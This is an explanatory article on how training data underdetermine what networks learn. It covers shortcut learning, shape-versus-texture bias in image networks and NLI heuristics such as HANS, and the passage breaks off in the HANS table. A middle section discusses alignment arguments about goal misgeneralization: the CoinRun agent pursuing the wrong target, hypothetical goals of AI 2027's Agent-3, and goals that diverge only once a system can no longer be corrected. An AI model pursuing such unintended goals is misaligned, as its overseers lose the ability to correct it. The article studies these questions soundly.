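# Shortcut learning as evidence that training data underdetermines capabilities as well as goals

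## Why learned goals are said to be less determined than learned capabilities

Machine learning makes software from examples rather than explicit instructions. To build a program that spots tumours in scans, engineers collect scans that doctors have labelled (the training data) and run a procedure that adjusts the numbers inside a neural network (its weights) until the network's outputs match the labels. The result is a rule that turns any possible scan into an output, including kinds of scan that nobody collected. Engineers can rarely read the rule off the weights in plain words, so they mostly judge it by its scores.

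Those scores come from two kinds of test. An in-distribution test uses new examples from the same source as the training data, usually a random portion set aside beforehand. An out-of-distribution test uses examples that differ systematically from the training data, such as scans from a hospital that contributed none of the training scans. Several rules can fit the training data about equally well and pass the in-distribution test but still disagree on other inputs, in which case the training data underdetermine the rule.

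Writers on AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems pursue what their designers intend, have mostly worried that training underdetermines a system's goals. They argue that training pushes a system toward competence, because there is roughly one way to be right about the world, but doesn't settle what goals the system will use that competence to pursue. Research on shortcut learning, in which a network scores well by using a rule other than the intended skill, suggests that training underdetermines competence too. How much this weakens the argument about goals depends on what "underdetermined" means in each case.

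### Stars and moons

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, trained a small network of three fully connected layers to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were bigger and always sat at the top right or bottom left, while the moons sat at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules therefore label the training set correctly: classifying by shape, by number of white pixels, or by location. The network did very well on an in-distribution test with the same regularities. When the researchers removed the correlation between object and location, its accuracy fell to random guessing, because it had learned to classify by location.

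How each rule would fare on different tests follows from its definition.

| Rule | Training set and in-distribution test | Sizes randomized | Locations randomized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | correct | correct | correct |
| White-pixel count | correct | fails | correct |
| Location | correct | correct | fails |

No number of additional examples of the original kind would distinguish the three rules. An out-of-distribution test helps only if it breaks the regularity that the shortcut depends on. If the researchers had randomized only the sizes, the location network would have passed, and a reader might have concluded that it recognized shapes. Distinguishing two rules requires a disambiguating example, an input on which they give different answers. For example, a single star at the top left is a star by shape but a moon by location.

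Geirhos and colleagues sort such rules into four nested sets. The first and largest contains every possible rule, including useless ones such as answering "star" whenever the picture has a white pixel. The second contains the rules that get the training set right, some of which overfit and so fail on new examples from the same source. The third contains the rules that also pass an in-distribution test, including shortcuts, which fail out of distribution. The fourth contains the intended solution, which still works out of distribution. Standard benchmarks can show that a rule belongs to the third set, but not whether it belongs to the fourth. Which rules belong to the fourth also depends on what people intend. Most humans would have had shape in mind, but nothing in the pictures makes it the correct criterion.

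When several rules fit the training data, the factors besides the data that push training toward one of them are usually called inductive bias. They include the network's architecture, the loss function (the formula that scores errors during training) and the procedure that adjusts the weights. In the toy case, architecture alone matters a great deal. Geirhos and colleagues note that a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters all over an image, could not have taken the location shortcut, even with identical pictures.

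### How much the data leave open

A formal version of the idea needs only a set of rules and a way to compare them. Let $P$ be the source of the training examples and $\mathrm{err}_P(h)$ the share of examples from $P$ that a rule $h$ gets wrong. Choose a small threshold $r$ and collect every rule available to the learner that stays within it:

$$H_r = \{h : \mathrm{err}_P(h) \le r\}$$

Then choose a new distribution $Q$ and ask how often two members of this set can disagree there:

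$$U(r,Q) = \sup_{h,h' \in H_r} \Pr_{x \sim Q}[h(x) \ne h'(x)]$$

The "sup" picks out the pair that disagrees most. *On Localized Discrepancy for Domain Adaptation* (Zhang, Long and colleagues, 2020) defines nearly the same quantity, but subtracts the rate at which that pair disagrees on $P$. This rate is small because two rules that each err on at most a share $r$ of the training source can disagree on at most $2r$ of it. Low training error therefore guarantees that the rules nearly agree on inputs like the training data, but by itself it guarantees nothing on $Q$.

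The choice of $Q$ matters as much as the data. If $Q$ puts stars and moons in all four corners equally often, the shape rule and the location rule disagree on half the pictures. If $Q$ puts every object in a corner where it never appeared in training, they disagree on all of them. Zhang and colleagues give a geometric example in which the available rules are straight lines that cut a square in two, and the correct one is a vertical line down the middle. If the training points come from the whole square and the test points from a horizontal segment across its centre, their measure is zero. If the two are swapped, the measure is one, because every line through the segment's midpoint fits the training data perfectly whatever its tilt, and two nearly flat lines that lean opposite ways give opposite labels to almost the whole square. The measure therefore depends on how much of the square the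 training data covers, even when the rules and the right answer stay the same.

Underdetermination is the opposite of identifiability, which means that the data fix the answer, either exactly or up to differences that do not matter for the purpose. In *Diversify and Disambiguate*, Lee, Yao and Finn (2022) make "differences that do not matter" precise by treating two well-fitting rules as the same if they give the same answers on every example in a sample from the new distribution. *Help Me Help You* (2024), a paper on transfer learning, instead compares rules with the intended answer. Its "weak modulus of transfer" is the worst error on $Q$ among rules with low error on $P$. If that worst error shrinks toward zero as training error does, the training source settles everything that matters on $Q$, even where the fitting rules still differ in other respects.

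Data can determine one property of a system without determining another. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) shows this with a standard epidemic model, whose two unknowns are the transmission rate $\beta$ and the average number of days $D$ that a patient stays infectious. Early on, when almost everyone is still susceptible, infections grow exponentially at the rate $\beta - 1/D$, so early case counts determine only that difference. A growth rate of 0.2 a day fits both $\beta = 0.3$ with $D = 10$ and $\beta = 0.7$ with $D = 2$. Starting from a small outbreak, the model predicts that the ten-day infection will peak with about 30 per cent of the population ill at once, and the two-day infection with less than 5 per cent. More early counts would not distinguish the two cases, but later counts would, as would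 a clinical study of how long patients stay infectious.

Disagreement can also be measured across a whole set of near-equally good models, not only between the worst pair. Statisticians call this a Rashomon set, after the film in which witnesses give incompatible accounts of one event. *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* (2026) defines it as all models whose error lies within a tolerance of some satisfactory reference model. *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (2019) defines ambiguity as the share of examples whose predicted label changes under at least one competing model. Ambiguity can be large even when every pair of models mostly agrees, because different models depart from the reference on different examples. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) reports ambiguity of up to about 50 per cent among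 models of similar accuracy, which does not mean that two typical models disagree half the time.

### What exists and what training finds

For neural networks, $U(r,Q)$ is in one sense too easy to make large. A big enough network can approximate any function, so for any behavior outside the training data, some setting of the weights fits the data and produces that behavior. This is true of every skill and every goal, even before training. The existence of disagreeing rules shows that the data alone do not determine the outcome, but we can't predict from it what an actual training run will produce.

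A stronger finding is that training actually reaches different rules. D'Amour and colleagues call a training pipeline underspecified when it can return many predictors that do equally well on held-out data from the training domain. To detect this, they retrain a model several times while changing something that shouldn't matter, such as the random seed (the number that sets the starting weights and other chance elements of a run). They confirm that the in-distribution scores match, then compare the copies on tests of some other behaviour. Differences among the copies are good evidence that the pipeline leaves something undetermined. *Allocation Multiplicity* (2025) lists further sources of variety, from the choice of features to how the designers frame the problem. As D'Amour and colleagues acknowledge, retraining samples only a small part of the set of rules that fit the data, so agreement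 among the copies is weak evidence that the data determined the rule.

Agreement between training runs is weak evidence that they learned the intended rule, because they may all have learned the same unintended one. Inductive bias can cause this, as when shape and location fit the data equally well but a given architecture learns location every time. The data can also cause it. D'Amour and colleagues cite a skin-cancer classifier that relied on surgical ink, which doctors had drawn around lesions they judged cancerous. The doctors may have known things the image did not show, in which case a rule that ignored the ink would have scored worse on the training distribution. The data would then favour the wrong rule, so it would be a mistake to call the result underdetermination.

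If repeated training runs produce different behavior, a developer can train several models and keep one that behaves well on further tests. This does not help if every run learns the same shortcut, and the developer then has to change the data, the architecture or the loss. If the training data directly reward the shortcut, more data of the same kind will reinforce it.

### The claim about goals

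Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which researches risks from advanced AI, set out the asymmetry between capabilities and goals in a 2022 essay. Earlier that year, MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky had included a shorter version of the argument in *AGI Ruin*, a list of reasons to expect disaster from artificial general intelligence. Their combined argument has four premises.

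1. Very different training tasks teach the same general lessons about forming accurate beliefs and choosing effective actions, and a simple logical structure underlies those lessons.
2. Errors in this general competence show up during training. A false belief leads to false predictions, the predictions raise the loss, and the next adjustment of the weights corrects the belief.
3. The same competence can serve many different objectives.
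4. An objective that coincides with the intended one in every training situation and departs from it elsewhere earns the same score, so training does not correct it.

Soares and Yudkowsky conclude that once a system becomes competent far outside the situations it was trained in, its competence will carry over but, by default, the intended objective will not. Soares describes competence as an "attractor well" that many kinds of training lead to, and the objective as a "free parameter". Yudkowsky uses the phrase "reality hits back" to describe how false beliefs get corrected.

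The conclusion applies only to systems whose abilities already generalize very far, and Soares explicitly treats good behaviour in weaker systems as little evidence either way. A three-layer network that confuses stars with moons therefore does not refute the conclusion, though it is relevant to the premises.

*Without fundamental advances, misalignment and catastrophe are the default outcomes* argues that many different goals are compatible with the same behaviour, so training on behaviour specifies a system's goals very imprecisely. The *AI Goals Forecast*, part of the AI 2027 scenario about the near future of AI, lists goals that a fictional system called Agent-3 might have after training. These include high scores themselves, things that went along with high scores in training (such as knowledge or resources), and goals inherited from its early training on internet text. Each could produce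 much the same record in training.

In *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022) distinguish two kinds of failure. In a capability failure, which they call "capability misgeneralization", a system acts incompetently on new inputs. In goal misgeneralization, it competently pursues a goal other than the intended one. For example, an agent trained on the video game CoinRun, with the coin always at the end of the level, learned to run to the end and often ran past the coin once the experimenters moved it. Ngo and colleagues show why the distinction matters by describing a planner with one component that predicts the outcome of each action and another that scores those outcomes. Better prediction will usually reduce capability failures, but if the scoring component is wrong, better prediction can make matters worse because the planner moves more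 effectively toward the wrong outcome.

The argument also conflates two situations that shortcut researchers distinguish. The term "free parameter" suggests that many objectives fit the training data and nothing selects among them, so different training runs might produce different goals. Both writers' favourite analogy is human evolution, in which natural selection shaped humans for reproductive success and humans later invented contraception. That looks much more like one search process reliably producing the same unintended aims across a whole species. A developer would face quite different problems in the two cases.

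### The challenge from shortcuts

Shortcut learning casts doubt on the premise that training corrects errors of competence. Training corrected every wrong label the star-and-moon network gave, but the network still learned a false generalization about stars, because that generalization never produced a wrong label during training. Yudkowsky writes that reality does not hit back against things that are aligned with the loss on a limited range of cases and misaligned on a wider one. His description also fits shortcuts if "competent" replaces "aligned". Training can penalize only the errors that show up on training inputs, whether those are errors in beliefs, skills or aims.

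Several skills fit the training data, as do several objectives, so the existence of multiple fitting objectives does not by itself show that goals are less determined than capabilities. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that data alone rarely constrain a model sufficiently, and add that shortcut opportunities do not disappear when a dataset simply grows by orders of magnitude. They also describe shortcut failures as generalization in an unintended direction, which is close to how alignment researchers talk about goals.

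A defender of the asymmetry can reasonably reply that the stars and moons task is narrow and has two accidental regularities, whereas a system trained on text, code, games and laboratory results sees such varied data that few false rules fit all of it. This is roughly the premise that many tasks teach the same lessons. But it is a different argument from the one about fit. It assumes that broad training narrows the set of capabilities that fit the data faster, or further, than it narrows the set of goals that do, and that assumption needs its own evidence.

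### Degree and kind

Training data underdetermines capabilities to the extent that some policies (rules from situations to actions) that do well in training act incompetently on a new distribution $Q$. It underdetermines goals to the extent that some of the policies that do well in training act competently on $Q$ but toward aims other than the intended one.

The difference is one of degree if the remedies for shortcuts narrow both the goals and the capabilities that fit the training data, but at different rates. These remedies are more varied training data, disambiguating examples, and changes to inductive bias. A few disambiguating examples can be enough. Lee and colleagues trained a network with several output heads, all of which had to fit the training labels while their predictions on unlabelled examples from the new distribution stayed as close to statistically independent as possible.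 They then obtained labels for the examples on which the heads disagreed most and kept the most accurate head. On tasks where a spurious cue (an input feature that predicts the label in training but is not part of the intended rule) matched the label perfectly, four such labels gave better results than two fine-tuning methods achieved with 128. The method needs inputs on which the rival rules give different predictions, and someone who can label them correctly. If both are available for goals but harder to get, goals will take more work than skills, perhaps vastly more, but the difference will still be one of degree.

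Learned goals and capabilities differ in kind only if something fixes capabilities but in principle cannot fix goals, whatever data, labels or architecture the developers use. Prediction error is the obvious candidate, since a forecast can be checked against what happens, but the world contains no right answer about what to want. Another candidate is the usefulness of accurate beliefs for almost any aim. Showing that current training data leave goals open would not establish either candidate, because other data might settle the goals. Early case counts, for example, can never reveal how long an infection lasts, but examining patients can.

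Two goals could call for the same behaviour in every situation developers could safely stage, but different behaviour once the system can no longer be corrected. This is the hardest case for the view that learned goals and capabilities differ only in degree, because developers could not get an example that distinguishes the two goals until it was too late to use it. But capabilities have similar gaps, since nobody can check a forecast about the next century in time to train on it. Anyone who argues that the difference is one of kind therefore has to explain why learning from other situations can close such gaps for capabilities but could never do so for goals.

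## Images that set shape against texture

Ordinary photographs contain rival rules too, although nobody put them there deliberately, as the experimenters did in the stars and moons task. A cat nearly always has both the outline and the fur of a cat, so a network that labels cats correctly may be using the outline, the fur or both. Convolutional networks were usually thought to rely on the outline, with early layers detecting edges, later layers combining edges into parts such as wheels and windows, and the last layers putting the parts together into a car. But networks that could process only one small patch of a picture at a time also scored surprisingly well on ImageNet, a long-standing benchmark of about 1.3 million labelled photographs in 1,000 categories, which suggested that networks might not need outlines at all.

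To separate the two cues, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, made pictures in which they disagree. (A CNN is a convolutional neural network.)

### A cat with the skin of an elephant

The researchers started with 160 colour photographs of single objects on white backgrounds, ten for each of 16 everyday categories such as cat, car and bottle, and 48 pictures of textures, three per category. For animals, the texture was usually a close-up of skin or fur. Many manufactured objects, such as bottles, have no such distinctive surface, so the texture was a picture crowded with copies of the object. They used only photographs and textures that all four networks they planned to test already classified correctly. They then applied style transfer, which repaints one picture with the surface patterns of another while keeping the first picture's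 layout. This produced 1,280 images, including one of a cat with elephant skin.

Ten people saw each image for a fraction of a second and clicked on one of 16 icons. Their instructions told them that there was no right or wrong answer. The four networks, all trained on ImageNet, classified the same images, and the researchers translated their answers from the 1,000 ImageNet categories into the 16. They then computed what later papers call the shape bias:

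$$\text{shape bias} = \frac{n_s}{n_s + n_t}$$

Here $n_s$ is the number of answers that match the shape and $n_t$ the number that match the texture. The calculation excludes answers that match neither. People had a shape bias of 95.9 per cent. The networks ranged from 42.9 per cent for AlexNet to 17.2 per cent for VGG-16. GoogLeNet scored 31.2 per cent, and ResNet-50, which most of the later studies also use, scored 22.1 per cent.

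The human result didn't depend much on the instructions. A second group, told to ignore texture, answered almost exactly as the first had, and a third group, told to ignore shape, still leaned substantially towards shape. The network result was less stable. When Geirhos and colleagues filled the silhouette of one object with the texture of another, the networks leaned less strongly towards texture. Geirhos and colleagues thought these images were harder to interpret, but the difference was an early sign that the size of the bias depends on how the images are made.

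They also tried a simpler design that removed texture altogether. Networks did much worse than people on black silhouettes and worse still on line drawings. But a network that has only processed photographs might fail on a line drawing because drawings are unfamiliar, whatever cue it normally uses. They preferred the repainted images mainly because these stay closer to the statistics of photographs.

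### Retraining on painted photographs

To test whether convolutional networks classify by texture because of their architecture, Geirhos and colleagues repainted every ImageNet picture in the style of a painting chosen at random from about 79,000, and called the result Stylized-ImageNet. A repainted lemur keeps its overall shape but loses its fur, and its new texture gives no clue to the label, so the picture works as a disambiguating example. Training a ResNet-50 on Stylized-ImageNet raised its shape bias from 22 to 81 per cent, which shows that its architecture had not forced it to rely on texture.

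The architecture was the same before and after retraining, so it cannot have forced the network to use texture. The retrained network started with weights from ordinary ImageNet training, because this gave better results. The experiment shows that training data can change which rule a network uses, but it is less informative about what an untrained network would learn from painted pictures alone.

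The same paper contains good evidence that ImageNet only loosely constrains the rule a network learns, since a network can do fairly well on it without access to overall shape. Some of the networks tested could only add up evidence from separate windows of nine by nine pixels, which are too small to contain an outline. Such a network had the right category among its five best guesses for 70 per cent of ordinary ImageNet photographs, against 92.9 per cent for a normal ResNet-50. On the repainted images of Stylized-ImageNet, the small-window network's score fell to 10 per cent.

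Geirhos and colleagues also argued that relying on shape makes a network more robust, but their evidence is mixed. In their own tests, the network retrained on paintings performed better than the original on every distortion except blur. On a separate benchmark of 15 kinds of image corruption, it did slightly worse than the original, with an error score of 77.3 against 76.7. A network trained on both photographs and paintings did clearly better, with a score of 69.3, but it may have learned to use both shape and texture.

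### Where the preference comes from

Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, first tested whether shape is harder than texture for these networks to learn. They used a kind of figure from 1970s psychology, a large letter made up of many small copies of another letter. Networks trained to name the large letter did at least as well as networks trained to name the small ones, and AlexNet learned the large letter with less data and training time. The texture bias therefore had to come from something about ImageNet training.

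Much of the effect came from augmentation, which means altering the training pictures so that a network never gets the same one twice. The standard method cuts out a random piece of each photograph, sometimes as little as 8 per cent of its area, and enlarges it, so a picture of a cat may be reduced to a patch of fur with no outline. When Hermann and colleagues used the centre of each picture instead, the shape bias of a ResNet-50 rose from 19.5 to 28.4 per cent. When they took larger random pieces, distorted the colours, added blur and noise, and trained for longer, it reached 62.2 per cent without any painted pictures. ImageNet accuracy fell from 76.6 to 71.1 per cent, while accuracy on hand-drawn sketches of the same categories rose from 22.4 to 30.5 per cent.

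The training objective mattered less. A ResNet-50 trained first to detect how far a picture had been rotated, and then to predict category labels, had a shape bias of 32.3 per cent, compared with 21.9 per cent for one trained on labels throughout. SimCLR, which trains a network to represent two altered versions of a picture similarly, gave 37 per cent. But a network trained on labels with SimCLR's alterations reached 40.4 per cent, so the alterations probably explain most of SimCLR's advantage. Architecture also had a small effect. Replacing convolution with attention, in which the picture's content determines how much each part influences another, lowered the shape bias only from 23.2 to 20.2 per cent.

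Underdetermination explains only part of this preference for texture, because training on random pieces of photographs favours texture, and so do some of the categories. ImageNet has many breeds of dog, which differ more in coat than in outline. A network that ignored texture would score worse on these pictures during training, so the data favour texture here, much as the surgical ink on skin photographs favoured a rule that used ink. *Quantifying and Inducing Shape Bias in CNNs via Max-Pool Dilation* (Sawada, Iwata and Okuda, 2026) compared a standard network with one whose filters are spread more widely to pick up larger structures. With only the final layer retrained for each task, the second network was 3.1 percentage points better on sketches and 26.5 points worse on dog breeds. Whether texture counts as a shortcut therefore depends on the task, since texture is much more useful for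 identifying a breed of dog than for recognising a cat in a sketch.

Networks with similar ImageNet accuracy do have some freedom in how much they rely on shape, though. In the SimCLR comparison, the ordinary ResNet-50 and the one trained on labels with SimCLR's image augmentations had nearly the same accuracy, 75.8 and 76.3 per cent, but shape biases of 21.9 and 40.4 per cent.

A network can have a low shape bias and still have learned something about shape. Hermann and colleagues froze their trained networks and trained a linear classifier to identify an image's shape category from the activity in the last convolutional layer. On images with conflicting cues, the classifier was right 77.9 per cent of the time for AlexNet and 66.2 per cent for ResNet-50, compared with 6.25 per cent for guessing. In AlexNet, shape was easier to read out than texture. Accuracy on shape fell in later layers,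 which suggests that the last stages of the network discard shape information extracted earlier.

The linear classifier was trained on shape labels, so its success shows only that the information is present, not that the network could use it without further training. Still, this is one of several signs that networks contain skills their outputs don't reflect. Training seems to have produced much of what a network needs to recognize shapes, but to have left open, or settled the wrong way, how much its answer should depend on them.

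### Removing one cue at a time

The repainted images became the standard way to measure what image networks rely on. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) argue in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* that these images never isolated texture, because style transfer also carries over colours and small contours. They add that style transfer paints the texture across the background, so the texture category occupies more of the picture than the shape category does. They also object that the icons people clicked on were simple outlines, which may have nudged people towards shape.

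The complaint about contours is especially serious for manufactured objects. The "texture" of a bottle, for example, was an image of many bottles, each with its own outline. Geirhos and colleagues knew this and counted such images as texture because the pattern repeats. A network that recognized the small bottle shapes would therefore have scored as biased towards texture.

Burgert and colleagues instead removed one cue at a time and measured how much accuracy was left. Cutting a picture into a three-by-three grid and shuffling the pieces destroys its overall layout, and using a six-by-six grid also breaks up local shapes such as an ear or a wheel. A smoothing filter that preserves strong edges reduces texture, and conversion to greyscale removes colour. Twenty people took part, choosing from written category names instead of icons. The table gives the percentage of original accuracy that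 remained after each change. The vision transformer is a network built on attention, and CLIP is one trained to match pictures with their captions.

| | Overall layout disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture reduced | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| ResNet-50, standard training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
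| Vision transformer | 93.0 | 63.6 | 92.1 | 97.7 |
| CLIP | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 | 98.4 |

The standard ResNet-50 kept about 80 per cent of its accuracy when much of the texture was removed, but only 28 per cent when shuffling pieces of the picture removed local shape. These results suggest that the network doesn't classify by texture alone, since shuffling leaves the texture inside each piece intact and should hardly have affected such a network. But the network also differed from people, who kept 76 per cent of their accuracy on the same shuffled pictures.

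The experiment's design inflates the 80 per cent figure. Burgert and colleagues chose most of their 800 pictures because an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 had classified them most confidently, then tested the same kind of network on them. Such pictures probably contain several cues that are each sufficient, so removing one has little effect. When they repeated the measurement across all 1,000 ImageNet classes, the average was 62 per cent without texture and 24 per cent without local shape. Distinguishing 1,000 classes is also harder than distinguishing 16, so the choice of pictures may not explain the whole drop from 80 per cent. Local shape remained the more important cue in 88 per cent of classes.

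The two treatments also differ in strength. By the researchers' measurements, smoothing left about half of the texture signal, whereas six-by-six shuffling left less than a fifth of the shape signal. Part of the difference between 80 and 28 per cent may therefore reflect the greater strength of shuffling. Shuffling also adds artificial edges where the pieces meet, which could impair a network's performance for reasons unrelated to the loss of shape. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that neither treatment removes its cue completely and that both can introduce artefacts.

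A more basic limit is that removing a cue shows only whether a viewer can manage without it. People kept 96.5 per cent of their accuracy after the three-by-three shuffle because the pictures were easy enough to recognize without the overall layout of objects, not because people ignore it. Putting two cues in conflict shows which one prevails when both are present. A network could manage fairly well without texture and still follow texture whenever it clashes with shape, so the two sets of results are compatible. Together they support the conclusion that a conventionally trained ResNet-50 depends on small-scale detail much more than people do. Whether to call that detail texture or local shape is partly a matter of definition.

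The removal tests do support the earlier finding that the training pictures matter a great deal. Burgert and colleagues trained ResNet-50 networks from scratch on medical images and on aerial and satellite images. The medical networks stood out for their reliance on colour, and the aerial and satellite networks for their reliance on texture, which makes sense for classes such as farmland. Networks with the same architecture and basic training recipe relied on different cues because different cues predicted the labels.

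### What the shape-bias score leaves out

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, criticize the shape-bias score as well as the images. Suppose one network names the shape correctly in 8 per cent of images and the texture in 2 per cent, while another manages 80 and 20 per cent. Both have a shape bias of 80 per cent, although the first network correctly names either the shape or the texture in only 10 per cent of images.

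The earlier results of Hermann and colleagues show this problem in practice. Their ResNet-50 that first learned to detect rotations had a higher shape bias than the ordinary one, 32.3 against 21.9 per cent, but it named the shape correctly only slightly more often, in 14.2 instead of 13.5 per cent of images. Nearly all of the difference came from naming the texture correctly less often, in 29.8 per cent of images instead of 48.2. Their strongest augmentations, by contrast, did improve shape recognition, raising correct shape answers from 11.7 to 38.3 per cent.

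The score also depends on which answers are allowed. Researchers usually consider only the benchmark's own categories. When Kim and colleagues let ImageNet-trained convolutional networks answer with any of the 1,000 ImageNet labels, the networks named the shape in 4 per cent of the images on average and the texture in 21 per cent. With the restricted set of answers, the averages were 20 and 30 per cent. For the same networks and images, the shape bias calculated from these averages would be 16 per cent with the full set of labels and 40 per cent with the restricted set. With the full set, about three-quarters of the answers matched neither cue, so the shape bias describes only about a quarter of the networks' answers.

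People also had trouble with these images. Kim and colleagues asked 88 participants to identify the shape or the texture in a sample and measured how well they agreed, with 0 meaning no better than chance and 1 meaning perfect agreement. Agreement was 0.73 for shape but only 0.29 for texture. The strong human preference for shape may therefore be partly due to textures that people could not identify after the style transfer. This probably doesn't explain the whole preference, since illegible textures should have hindered the networks too, and the networks named textures far more often than shapes.

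Their replacement benchmark has 6,000 images in 20 categories. People recognize ten of the categories mainly by shape, such as hourglasses, and ten mainly by texture, such as brain coral. The benchmark isolates each cue as far as possible and records how high a network ranks the correct label among all 1,000, scoring shape and texture separately. The ResNet-50's strong preference for texture disappeared on this benchmark, where texture made up 49 per cent of its combined score, compared with 77 per cent on the older images.

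There are reasons to be cautious about that result. Kim and colleagues picked categories that both networks and people could recognize, and they validated the benchmark partly by checking that training methods had the effects they expected, such as increasing the use of shape. Those expectations could be wrong. A test with pure cues also measures whether a network can use shape when no other cue is available, not what it would do with a picture that contains both shape and texture.

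### Newer training methods and newer models

The most striking change in shape bias so far comes from imitating how human eyesight develops. A newborn's sight is blurred, nearly colourless and insensitive to faint contrasts, and it improves over years. Networks usually train on sharp colour photographs from the start. In *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025) gathered measurements of human eyesight from birth to the age of 25 and turned them into a training schedule. Early in training, they blurred each picture and removed most of its colour and its weakest spatial patterns, then relaxed these restrictions step by step.

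A ResNet-50 trained in the ordinary way on 1.5 million photographs in 565 categories had a shape bias of 34 per cent on the repainted images. The version of the schedule that most favoured shape raised this to 90 per cent, close to the human figure. A milder version raised it to 70 per cent, and the resulting network was 65 per cent accurate on ordinary photographs, against 63 per cent for the conventional network. These last two networks had the same architecture, photographs and labels, but the gap between their shape biases was wider than in the SimCLR comparison.

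Restricting contrast contributed most to the network's preference for shape. In a version that balanced shape against accuracy, the network gave 85 per cent of its answers by shape under the full schedule, 73 per cent with contrast restriction alone and 41 per cent with blur alone. When Lu and colleagues applied the same range of restrictions in random order instead of from infancy to adulthood, the network gave fewer answers by shape. The order of the training pictures, as well as their content, therefore influenced which rule the network learned.

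Ordinary training on labels evidently still produces texture bias. Gowda, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training*, list it among the weaknesses of such training and attribute it to the labels, which name a category without describing the attributes that define it. They test whether a language model can supply some of what the labels leave out.

Networks trained on pictures paired with text have access to more of that structure, but whether they use shape as people do depends on the test. In the removal experiments of Burgert and colleagues, CLIP came closer to people than any other network did, and after the six-by-six shuffle it kept almost exactly the same share of its accuracy as people did. On the repainted images, Kim and colleagues found a statistically clear preference for shape in only one of three models from OpenCLIP, an open version of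 CLIP, but on their own benchmark they found it in all three.

In a third kind of test, Lu and colleagues used scenes whose elements together form a hidden shape. They counted how often a model's answer named the shape and how often it named the scene. A version of CLIP named the shape in 15.5 per cent of the images. Large vision-language models also scored low, even when explicitly asked to look for the shape: GPT-4o managed 15.2 per cent, Llama 4 Scout 12.5 and Gemini 2.0 Flash 21.2. A ResNet-50 trained on the most shape-oriented developmental schedule reached 36.2 per cent. The vision-language models date from 2024 and 2025, so their scores are a poor guide to what current systems can do.

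The network that had seemed to recognise shapes in the repainted images also did poorly on the hidden shapes. This ResNet-50, trained on painted pictures, has one of the highest shape biases on record, yet it found the hidden shape in only 14.3 per cent of scenes, against 8.7 per cent for an ordinary ResNet-50. Lu and colleagues found that its internal representations grouped the pictures mainly by scene. It had learned to disregard surfaces, but apparently not to assemble a shape from scattered parts. A test with repainted images can't distinguish these two abilities, because either one is enough to choose "cat" over "elephant".

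A low shape bias is just as ambiguous. A network could get one by classifying textures, by recognizing small contours that style transfer copied along with the texture, or by adding up evidence from the whole picture, including the background. The repainted images are disambiguating examples for one pair of rules. People and conventional networks clearly respond differently to them, so the networks did not learn the human rule, even though they do well on ordinary photographs. To find out which rule the networks learned instead, researchers need further disambiguating examples, which they can make only for rules that somebody has thought of.

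## Language-inference tests on which simple heuristics fail

Researchers can make disambiguating examples more precisely with sentences than with pictures. Style transfer copies colours and small contours along with a texture, whereas someone who swaps two nouns in a sentence knows exactly what has changed. Much of this work uses natural language inference (NLI), in which a system reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise implies the hypothesis ("entailment"), rules it out ("contradiction"), or does neither ("neutral").

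### Guessing the answer from the second sentence

Early work relied mainly on two large NLI datasets, SNLI and its more varied successor, MNLI. For both, crowd workers received a premise and wrote three hypotheses, one for each possible answer. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained and tested a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone. It chose the right answer for 67 per cent of the SNLI test examples and about 53 per cent of the MNLI ones. Always giving the most common answer would have scored about 35 per cent.

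The workers' writing habits made the answers predictable. Given a premise about a woman selling bamboo sticks on a loading dock, a worker wrote a neutral hypothesis by adding that she wanted to provide for her family, and a contradiction by saying that she was not taking money. Across MNLI, "no", "never" and "nothing" became signs of contradiction, and vague words such as "some" and "various" became signs of entailment. Some habits may have come from the instructions. The SNLI guidelines illustrated entailment with a hypothesis about animals outdoors, and "animal" and "outdoors" are both among the words most typical of entailment in SNLI. Researchers call such by-products of data collection "annotation artefacts".

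Networks that read both sentences also seemed to benefit from the artefacts. Gururangan and colleagues retrained three such networks on MNLI. The best one correctly answered 87.6 per cent of the examples that the hypothesis-only classifier had got right, and 64.1 per cent of the rest. The second group may also be harder for other reasons. The network still did far better on it than guessing would, so it had probably learned something about inference as well.

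Annotation artefacts are weak evidence of underdetermination, for the same reason as the surgical ink on skin photographs. Negation does make contradiction more likely in MNLI, so a network that is unsure what a pair of sentences means will score better if it takes negation into account. Deleting the easy examples may only replace one artefact with another. If a developer drops every contradiction that contains "no", the word then predicts the other two labels. Replacing crowd workers with language models doesn't help much either. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) reports that hypothesis-only classifiers were also highly accurate on three datasets written by language models.

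### Three rules that usually work

In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) identified three heuristics that compare the two sentences but ignore most of what they mean. These heuristics give the right answer for most of the MNLI examples they apply to. The paper introduced a test set, HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems), on which each heuristic is wrong half the time.

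| Heuristic | Assume that a premise implies | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | any sentence made from its words | "The lawyer was advised by the actor", so "The actor advised the lawyer" | "The doctors visited the lawyer", so "The lawyer visited the doctors" |
| Subsequence | any unbroken run of its words | "Angry tourists helped the lawyer", so "Tourists helped the lawyer" | "The senator near the lawyer danced", so "The lawyer danced" |
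| Constituent | any complete grammatical unit within it | "Before the actor slept, the senator ran", so "The actor slept" | "If the actor slept, the judge saw the artist", so "The actor slept" |

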